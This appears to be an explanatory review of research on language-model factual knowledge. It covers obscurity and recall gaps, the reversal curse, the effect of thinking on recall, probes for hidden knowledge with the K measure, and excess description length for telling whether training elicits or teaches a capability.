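Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects than about famous ones, and researchers have usually blamed limited capacity. To test this explanation, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, so the gap in recall was about four times the gap in encoding. The encoding gap was much larger in the small Gemma models.

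*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) still defends the capacity explanation. It fits an S-shaped curve to how well language models recall scholarly references, using only model size and how often the topic appears in training data. The curve explains about 60% of the variation among 16 models, and the pattern also holds across a larger set of 38. The paper interprets invented references as the result of compressing too much material into limited space.

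These results conflict with WikiProfile less than they seem to. The curve predicts what models output, which could be worse on rare topics because facts are stored less well, are harder to recall, or both. Scholarly references are also more obscure than most subjects with a Wikipedia page, so capacity may well be the main limit for them.

### The reversal curse

Models also struggle with reversed questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reversed questions on 74.0%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones.

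Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, described a much more extreme version of this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, the same order as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

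After training on statements that put a person's name before their description, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random name from the same data. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts stated in both orders didn't help. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt, so the failure wasn't a general inability to reason from "A is B" to "B is A".

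The researchers then tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those same parents' names, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Tom Cruise as her son. GPT-4 had ten tries at each question and needed only one success, so 33% overstates how often it would succeed in a single try. The comparison can't show exactly what caused the gap, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the parent or the child comes first in GPT-4's training text.

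### Memorised sentences and usable facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. As *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out, invented biographies separate recall from reasoning because a model can't derive one fact from another. (The city of work is an exception in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, since it depends on the employer.)

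Each model was trained on all the biographies, fine-tuned on questions about half of the people, and then tested on the same kind of question about the other half. Fine-tuning taught each model what the questions meant, but the model had to answer the test questions using what it had stored from the biographies.

When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model memorised the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences shuffled. A larger model, longer training or different fine-tuning couldn't make up for the lack of variety. Varying the biographies of only some people also raised accuracy for the others.

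Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the difference to what the model links each fact to. If a person's biography never varies, the model can predict "Princeton" from all the words before it, without connecting the city with the person's name. Varied biographies force the model to make that connection. Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements of the models' internal states support this explanation.

A model trained on one fixed biography per person would pass a test like WikiProfile's passage completion, because it can reproduce the text. But it would fail nearly every question, and fine-tuning wouldn't help. It is therefore debatable whether the model has stored facts that it can't retrieve or has only stored sentences. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that different tasks can use different parameters for the same fact, so completing a passage and answering a question may draw on separate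 traces in the model, one strong and one weak.

In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could answer direct questions almost perfectly and tested them on reversed questions, which gave a person's attributes and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question listed every attribute and asked only for a first name. It improved only when the training text put attributes before names.

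GPT-4 had a similar weakness with famous texts. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could supply the next one 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. It could find a preceding Bible verse, though, by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and quoting the verse with that number. Writing out these steps turned the reversed question into one the model could answer in the usual direction.

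Changes to training can reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama, which has a different training objective, scored 0%.

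### Recognition and hints

Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, not storage, because models can recognise answers they can't produce. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers take this as evidence that the models have learned the link in both directions.

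A model can choose the right answer to a reversed question without having stored the reversed link, because a list of options lets it work forwards. Given "Which band did Bobby Paterson form?" and the option "Love and Money", it can start from the band and check whether it recalls Paterson as the bassist, which requires only the direction it learned in training. In Berglund and colleagues' test, the model couldn't do this because it had to predict the name after reading the description, and they found no trace of the reversed link. The multiple-choice results still show that the fact is available in some form, so a failed reversed question doesn't show that the fact is missing altogether.

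The strength of evidence from recognition also depends on the baseline. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that, on some topics, small models almost never produce the right answer but still prefer it to a random wrong one at least 50% of the time. It concludes that the models favour the correct answer, but random guessing would also pick it 50% of the time.

A hint can test recall without listing possible answers. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. They compared this to giving someone the first sound of a word they can't quite remember. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion weights, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers of at least two tokens.

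Some of those corrections must be guesses. A model given "P" as the first letter of the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics may say Paris without knowing the answer. To check for this, Sok and colleagues also gave four of the models a wrong first token, such as "L" for London. The wrong token fit the same type of answer, and the model had assigned it about the same probability as the right one. They ran this test only on questions where the right first token wasn't among the model's likely candidates.

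If the hint merely narrowed the options, the models should have been equally confident after either token. They were more confident after the correct one on 60 to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models had stored something about many of the answers, but they could still have been guessing much of the time.

### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

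In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but didn't recall directly, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored. The comparison doesn't rule out inference, because encoded facts may also be easier to infer, but most of these questions offer little to reason about.

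Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's results by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, cutting the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The answers also became more consistent, so the models weren't simply producing more varied guesses. When the researchers asked the Gemma 3 models to write out steps, the models were more likely to give at least one right answer, but their answers became less consistent.

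Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined how thinking helps models recall facts. They tested three models whose thinking can be turned on or off, using 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from simple templates. Thinking raised pass@k on both sets even with 100 attempts, so it produced right answers that repeated sampling without it rarely reached. On SimpleQA-Verified, questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more from thinking than simple ones.

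To test whether the content of the thinking mattered, researchers first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

Using the phrase only once helped less than repeating it, so the benefit didn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding more filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, but results declined from about 4,000.

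Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots didn't help models with arithmetic. Recalling a fact may be different because it doesn't require the model to write down intermediate results. Gemini 2.5 Flash's developers also trained it to generate long text before answering, so it may have learned to use the extra processing.

Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts that appear in the thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the model with thinking turned off. The model did considerably better with the list than with meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the original thinking with the list worked as well as full thinking.

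In one case, the model was asked who the tenth king of Nepal was. Without thinking, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. It also answered correctly when given only the facts about the earlier kings. Such a list resembles a passage the model could have read in training, so thinking may help partly because the model writes its own version of the context that WikiProfile's encoding test supplies.

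The researchers conclude that recalled facts account for most of the benefit of thinking, but that conclusion gives extra weight to results with many attempts. For a single attempt, filler seems to matter more than recalled facts. Normal thinking raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified by 7.3 points to 27.9%, and filler alone produced 5.6 of those points. On EntityQuestions, normal thinking raised accuracy by 11.2 points to 56.9%, and filler alone produced 9.7. Recalled facts seem to supply most of the remaining gain. These shares are approximate because the figures come from separate analyses.

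### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model can state false facts in its thinking before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts using a model with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact was true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with false facts still did worse, but by a smaller margin. This result is a correlation, because they didn't insert false facts experimentally. A model that is about to fail may produce more errors of every kind.

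In one calculation, keeping only the attempts that contained facts, none of them false, raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. In practice, someone with a search engine could usually look up the answer instead. The calculation is more useful as a guide for training, since developers could reward models for recalling true facts before they answer.

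### Training models to recall

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to answer trivia questions. Its score on new questions from TriviaQA, the benchmark it trained on, rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On the harder SimpleQA, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which may be chance. The model's reasoning didn't look clearly better after training, and the model often just reached the right answer sooner.

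Prompting thinking models to "think step-by-step" also slightly improved their recall. GPT-5.2 went from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The reasoning these models do by default may therefore not be the best kind for recalling facts.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer without reasoning first. They removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, and the average relative gain across models and benchmarks was about 27%. None of the models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA.

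Before training, the models answered some of the Natural Questions test items incorrectly in all 128 samples. After training, they answered 6 to 13% of these correctly. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had stored those facts but almost never produced them. This is plausible, because a model with a 1% chance of success per sample would fail all 128 about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). Some of the new correct answers could instead be better guesses. Given 256 samples, the original models could nearly match the trained ones, which suggests that training mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce.

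### How much of the gap comes from the test

Part of the gap arises because WikiProfile sets a lower standard for encoding a fact than for knowing it. Suppose a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each of the six tests. It would encode 1 − 0.2² = 96% of facts but know only 0.8⁴ = 41%, even though the passage made no difference.

Results on the four questions aren't independent in practice, but requiring a model to pass all of them still has a large effect. Under this rule, GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of the facts it had encoded. The figure would be 17% if only the two direct questions counted, so about half of the gap comes from also requiring the reversed questions. Someone who thinks a model knows Love and Money's bassist if it can name him when asked would report a much smaller gap.

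The passage may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues had another model select facts that seemed hard to guess, and encoding stayed nearly complete in the strongest models even when the pass mark was 99% instead of 50%. A high pass mark removes lucky answers, but a model can still pass by making the same educated guess every time. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, which is rough evidence that the passages don't reveal the answers to every fluent model. A stronger model could still infer more from the same clues. Testing it on passages about events after its training ended would show how often it guesses right.

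The 95 to 98% figures apply to facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which are prominent even when few people visit the page. Gemini 2.5 Flash directly recalled 45% of WikiProfile's facts but answered only 20.6% of SimpleQA-Verified without thinking. WikiProfile can't show how many of the remaining SimpleQA facts the model has stored.

Calderon and colleagues also report that phrasing does not affect recall. They compared overall success rates for passage-like and casual wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. This seems to conflict with Faghih and colleagues' finding that rewording often changes whether a model answers a question correctly, but that finding concerns individual questions rather than overall success rates.

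Those rates can match even when many individual results differ between wordings. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly only in the passage-like wording and another 50 only in the casual one. Its total is the same for both, although the result depended on the wording for 100 questions. Because WikiProfile requires correct answers in both wordings, it would count all 100 facts as not known.

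## Knowledge read from a model's internal states

The tests described so far evaluate a model by its output. A model that never outputs a fact might still encode it in some form. Researchers who can run the model themselves can look for the fact in the numbers the model computes before it answers. Knowledge that they can measure in those numbers, but not in the model's outputs or output probabilities, is called hidden knowledge.

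### How a probe works

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state and passes it to the next layer. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at these numbers whether the model has recognised a right answer, so researchers train a probe to detect this.

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

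1. For each question, take one right answer and one wrong one, preferably a wrong one that the model itself generated.
2. Feed the model the question followed by each answer, and record the last token's hidden state at every layer.
3. For each layer, fit a formula that turns the hidden state h into a probability that the answer is right: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). Training sets b and the weights w, one for each number in h, and leaves the language model unchanged.
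4. Keep the layer whose probe does best on a separate set of questions, and use that probe on the test questions.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### Earlier steps

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models can check answers by showing a model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer was true, and measuring the probability of the reply "True". This score, P(True), needs no probe. They also fine-tuned models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that these predictions were accurate on familiar kinds of question, and that confidence tended to rise when the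 prompt contained relevant hints.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in hidden states without telling the probe which answers were right. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". They subtracted the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. They then trained the probe to minimise

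[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²,

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities it gives to the two versions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. For "Are cats mammals?", values of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, this method was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one label, and a probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA didn't fall.

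However, many features other than truth satisfy the formula. Suppose a probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for all other questions. Its loss is zero, although it detects only whether a question mentions an animal. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this kind of objection to Farquhar and colleagues (2023). Removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" leaves the next most prominent feature, which may not be knowledge.

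Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on labelled answers to detect a model's errors. How well the probes worked depended on which token's hidden states they used. In a reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the most informative hidden states are those at "Hartford". The table gives the AUC for two models on trivia and mathematics questions.

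| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True), applied to the answer alone | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe on the reply's last token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the answer's last token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Orgad and colleagues found that their probes worked on new tasks only if those tasks required skills similar to those needed for the training tasks, so the probes were not detecting a single general signal of truth. The researchers also found cases where the hidden states indicated the right answer even though the model kept generating a wrong one.

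### Knowing that an answer is wrong

A probe could detect errors without knowing the right answers, just by recognising hard questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using its hidden states from the question alone. The researchers then made the same prediction using a different model's hidden states.

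The other model's states usually worked about as well as the model's own. One reason is that two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so whatever predicts one model's errors mostly predicts the other's. On factual questions where the models differed, a model's own states worked better, but they closed only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. On mathematics, they had no advantage. The results were much the same for a model with 32 billion weights.

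### The measure K

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem of difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. Given some way of scoring answers, they take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and define

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A K of 1 means perfect knowledge under the ranking definition. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording.

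An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. The paper tests three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). An internal score can also use hidden states, and the paper uses a probe's output. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every possible external score, by more than chance would explain.

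The paper's example question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Answer | Right? | Generation probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
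| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure. The probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

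K depends only on the order of the scores, so the probe got a K of 1 although it scored "Volvo" barely above "BMW Group" and rated even "Volvo Buses" as more likely wrong than right. The example is also easier than it looks, because a program that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would get the same K.

### What the experiment found

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights answered each question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times with sampling. A larger model marked the answers. The researchers added the answer key's wording to the sampled answers for the 64% of questions where it was missing.

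The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models could often verify an answer they were unlikely to generate.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the answer key's wording a probability below 1%. Luck explains little of this, because the paper's counts imply that the models gave more than 200 different wrong answers to a typical question about a spouse, and a random score would rarely rank the right answer above all of them.

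The practical gain was small. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sampled answer and 23.7% for letting the probe choose. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the right one, but ensuring that would require already knowing the answer. A perfect judge would have scored 44.3% on the sampled answers alone, so the probe missed many right answers that the models produced, though some of those were probably guesses.

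### Whether the probe learned the answers itself

A probe might learn the answers itself, so Shin and colleagues considered prompts safer. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which researchers give words random labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its success on the real labels reflects its own capacity to memorise.

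Gekhman and colleagues trained each probe on 4,000 answers, and a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of that many examples. But they tested the probes on other facts, where memorised labels don't help, and removed any questions from the training set that also appeared in the test set.

Patterns shared by the training and test facts could still help the probe, as they did for tuned prompts on LAMA. A record label such as Columbia has many artists, so a probe could learn that "Columbia" is often right. *Inside-Out* doesn't run the random-network control that exposed this problem for prompts. Its questions about spouses are the least vulnerable, because the same name is rarely the right answer to two of them. The probe beat the external scores on those questions too.

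*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) also gives evidence that probes don't always find a signal. The researchers described an ant's moves on a grid to a model with 0.6 billion weights and asked it whether a given final position was correct. Every wrong position was the correct end of another path, so the position alone didn't give away the answer. The probe's AUC was 0.70 for paths of two or three moves but only 0.58 for paths of four to six, which the model couldn't follow.

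### Truth, plausibility and recall

A probe that predicts correctness on new facts may still be detecting something that tends to accompany truth, such as plausibility. Villuri and colleagues asked the same small model whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, and a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. When they removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, even though there was nothing left for a conclusion to follow from. Many false conclusions, especially negated ones, looked wrong on their own. When they made false conclusions by swapping who did what, the probe without premises fell to 0.59, while the one with premises scored 0.92. So the probe detected both plausibility and validity, and separating them required a carefully built test.

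Probe results can also depend on wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that some earlier truth probes failed on negated versions of their own training sentences. The probes themselves might have been at fault, so Haller and colleagues trained new ones on altered text. They added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements into French or Spanish. On simple true-or-false statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96, but true and false statements became harder to separate as the text grew less like ordinary writing. This happened in all four model families they tested, even on questions the model had answered correctly. *Inside-Out* used a single wording, so it can't show whether the hidden knowledge it reports would survive such changes.

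A probe trained on a model's right and wrong answers might also detect the model's uncertainty instead of whether each answer is true. A model may be unsure of the next word because it doesn't know the only right continuation, as after "Vänern is the largest lake in", or because many continuations are fine, as after "Vänern is". To distinguish these cases, Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on a small model's hidden states to predict, for words it was unsure about, whether a much larger model would be confident. The probes reached an AUC above 0.9, so hidden states do contain signs of missing knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the risk that their probe would rely on such signs by training only on questions the model had answered correctly, and pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. They also ranked answers only against others to the same question, so uncertainty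 about the question as a whole can't determine the ranking.

Hidden states might instead mark strong associations, whether true or false, and comparing answers to one question doesn't rule this out. For example, a model can wrongly name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two are strongly associated. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output changed. Errors that relied heavily on the name had hidden states much like those of correct answers. On Llama 3, detection methods scored an AUC of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest.

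Only 16% of Llama 3's errors relied on the name in this way, but the share was higher for well-known subjects. This limits what probes can detect, but it probably doesn't explain the results of *Inside-Out*. The wrong answers in that paper were sampled from the model, so they include its strongest false associations. A probe that measured only the strength of associations should rank answers about as badly as generation probability does, and the paper's probe ranked them much better.

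### Only three external scores

The definition in *Inside-Out* requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the paper tested only three. Changing the prompt that asks the model to check an answer, or combining several scores, might produce a better one. The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on 2,000 questions with known answers, while the external scores were not trained on any.

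Villuri and colleagues show how much the choice of external score can matter. On the logic task, their small model answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions and was wrong on half of them. But its raw score for "YES" usually exceeded its score for "NO" by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. That margin alone had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the probe. The scores therefore separated valid from invalid conclusions well, but they were all shifted towards "YES". Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by removing the shift. For a model with 8 billion weights, the AUC was 0.980 for the output scores and 0.989 for the probe.

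They conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. That holds for their task and is a good objection to studies that compare a probe only with the answers a model gives. But it doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. P(True) already compares the model's scores for two replies, and K depends only on how answers rank, so moving a cut-off wouldn't change K. Something else must explain why probes added much more for facts than for logic. Perhaps models use what they have worked out from a prompt more readily than what they have to recall.

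In another of their experiments, the models wrote conclusions in their own words. A baseline that used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, matched or beat the probes. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which can carry fewer such clues, but the paper doesn't include a similar baseline.

### The added answers

The most surprising claim is that models perfectly know answers they never produce. It depends on answers that the researchers took from Wikidata and added to the list of sampled ones. The added answers might differ in style from the sampled ones, so a probe could favour them because their wording is tidier.

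The paper's appendix adds to this concern. Every right answer used to train the probe matched the answer key exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces more unusual text. The probe may therefore have partly learned to treat names as right when they are written as they appear in Wikidata. The test's wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, so most should be ordinary names such as "BMW", but some had extra words attached.

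The appendix reports no check for this, though the researchers could easily run one. They could add the Wikidata answer from a different question, such as the name of another person's spouse, and count how often the probe ranked it first. Until someone does this, the 9% figure is less secure than the 40% gap. Style may also explain part of the 40% gap, since the average K includes the added answers.

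### Other tasks and larger models

*Inside-Out* tested models only up to 9 billion weights because sampling and marking so many answers is resource-intensive. Later studies cover other tasks and some larger models, but their comparisons are less demanding.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model on every benchmark, and the second was often more than 90% accurate. The hidden states therefore contained information about both the right answer and the wrong one the model was about to give. As with the small model that always answered "YES", correcting the output scores for a preference for certain options might remove some of the gap between the first probe's accuracy and the model's.

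*Revealing economic facts* (2025) asked models with 1 to 70 billion weights, including one that thinks at length before answering, to estimate economic statistics. It also fitted simple linear formulas to estimate the same statistics from the models' hidden states. Formulas fitted to only a few dozen known values were often more accurate than the models' written estimates, especially for less common statistics. The gap therefore isn't limited to small models or to models that answer without thinking. But some of the formulas' estimates may come from related information in the hidden states, not from stored figures. If the hidden states show how rich a region is, a formula can estimate the region's unemployment rate even if the model never stored that rate.

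### Right answers among the less likely tokens

Some researchers look for unexpressed knowledge without a probe by checking whether the right answer appears among the tokens a model ranked highly but didn't choose. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. They define Hits@k as the share of questions where one of the k most probable tokens matches the right answer. On questions drawn from Wikipedia data, Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% on Hits@1 and 57.9% on Hits@5.

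These figures are weak evidence of knowledge, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive letters with the answer, so "the" would match "Netherlands". Even the score for a single token seems inflated, because the same model's ordinary accuracy was between 5.1% and 9.8%, depending on how well known the subjects were. The measure also has no baseline. A list of likely capitals for Washington state would include several of its cities, and the right one could be among them even if the model had not learned which city is the capital.

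Another of their experiments is more convincing because the model had to produce the whole answer. Their prompt allowed the model to answer "unsure", but they blocked the tokens for that reply so that it had to name something. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the best-known subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, but the 8B model's only from 9.8% to 13.6%. Some of the new correct answers may still be guesses.

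### Sentence probabilities and answers about sentences

Two ways of using a model's output to test the same knowledge can also give different results. Hu and Frank tested grammar with pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and their results differed depending on whether they compared the sentences' probabilities or asked the model about them. Hu and Levy had argued in 2023 that asking a model is no substitute for measuring the probabilities.

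*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared both methods on about 1,000 pairs of sentences, using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Both methods gave high accuracy, but they often disagreed about which pairs the model got right. Two methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs even if their errors were unrelated (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Song and colleagues therefore measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found a value of about 0.25.

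They also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. They found no advantage, either for grammar or for choosing the next word of a text. Asking a model about a sentence therefore isn't a reliable way to find out what probability it gives that sentence.

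In tests by Song and colleagues, models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better on grammar when the researchers compared probabilities, but larger models did better when asked. A tester who used only one method would therefore underestimate some of the models. Song and colleagues treat the probabilities as the model's real knowledge of grammar, which these results make hard to accept for large models. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words and subject are, so it is an imperfect measure of grammar.

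## Whether further training reveals a capability or teaches it

When Yang and colleagues trained models to answer trivia questions, the models also improved on questions whose answers weren't in the training data, so the models had probably already stored most of the answers they began to get right. Training results are usually harder to interpret. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of chemistry problems, and 60% after fine-tuning on a few hundred worked solutions to similar problems. It may already have had the ability and only needed to learn when to use it, or it may have learned the chemistry from the solutions.

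Further training can elicit an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. The score before training can't distinguish these cases, because a model can score zero whether it lacks the ability or just doesn't show it. The difference matters for safety, since someone with little data and computing power might be able to elicit a dangerous ability that a model already has, but not teach it to a model that lacks it.

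*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes revealing a capability from teaching it by how much information training has to supply. If a model already has the capability, training only has to indicate which capability to use, and this takes little information. Otherwise, training has to supply the capability itself.

### Counting the bits

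To measure this information, Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using a code with short messages for answers to which the model assigns a high probability. An answer with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so later answers tend to take fewer bits.

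Part of the total cost has nothing to do with learning, because even the final model can't predict every answer. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts that part:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average cost per answer on new questions.

If the answers are coin flips, each takes 1 bit to encode, and the final model still needs 1 bit for each new flip. After 1,000 examples the EDL is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 bits, even if the model has memorised every flip. EDL therefore counts only learning that helps with new questions.

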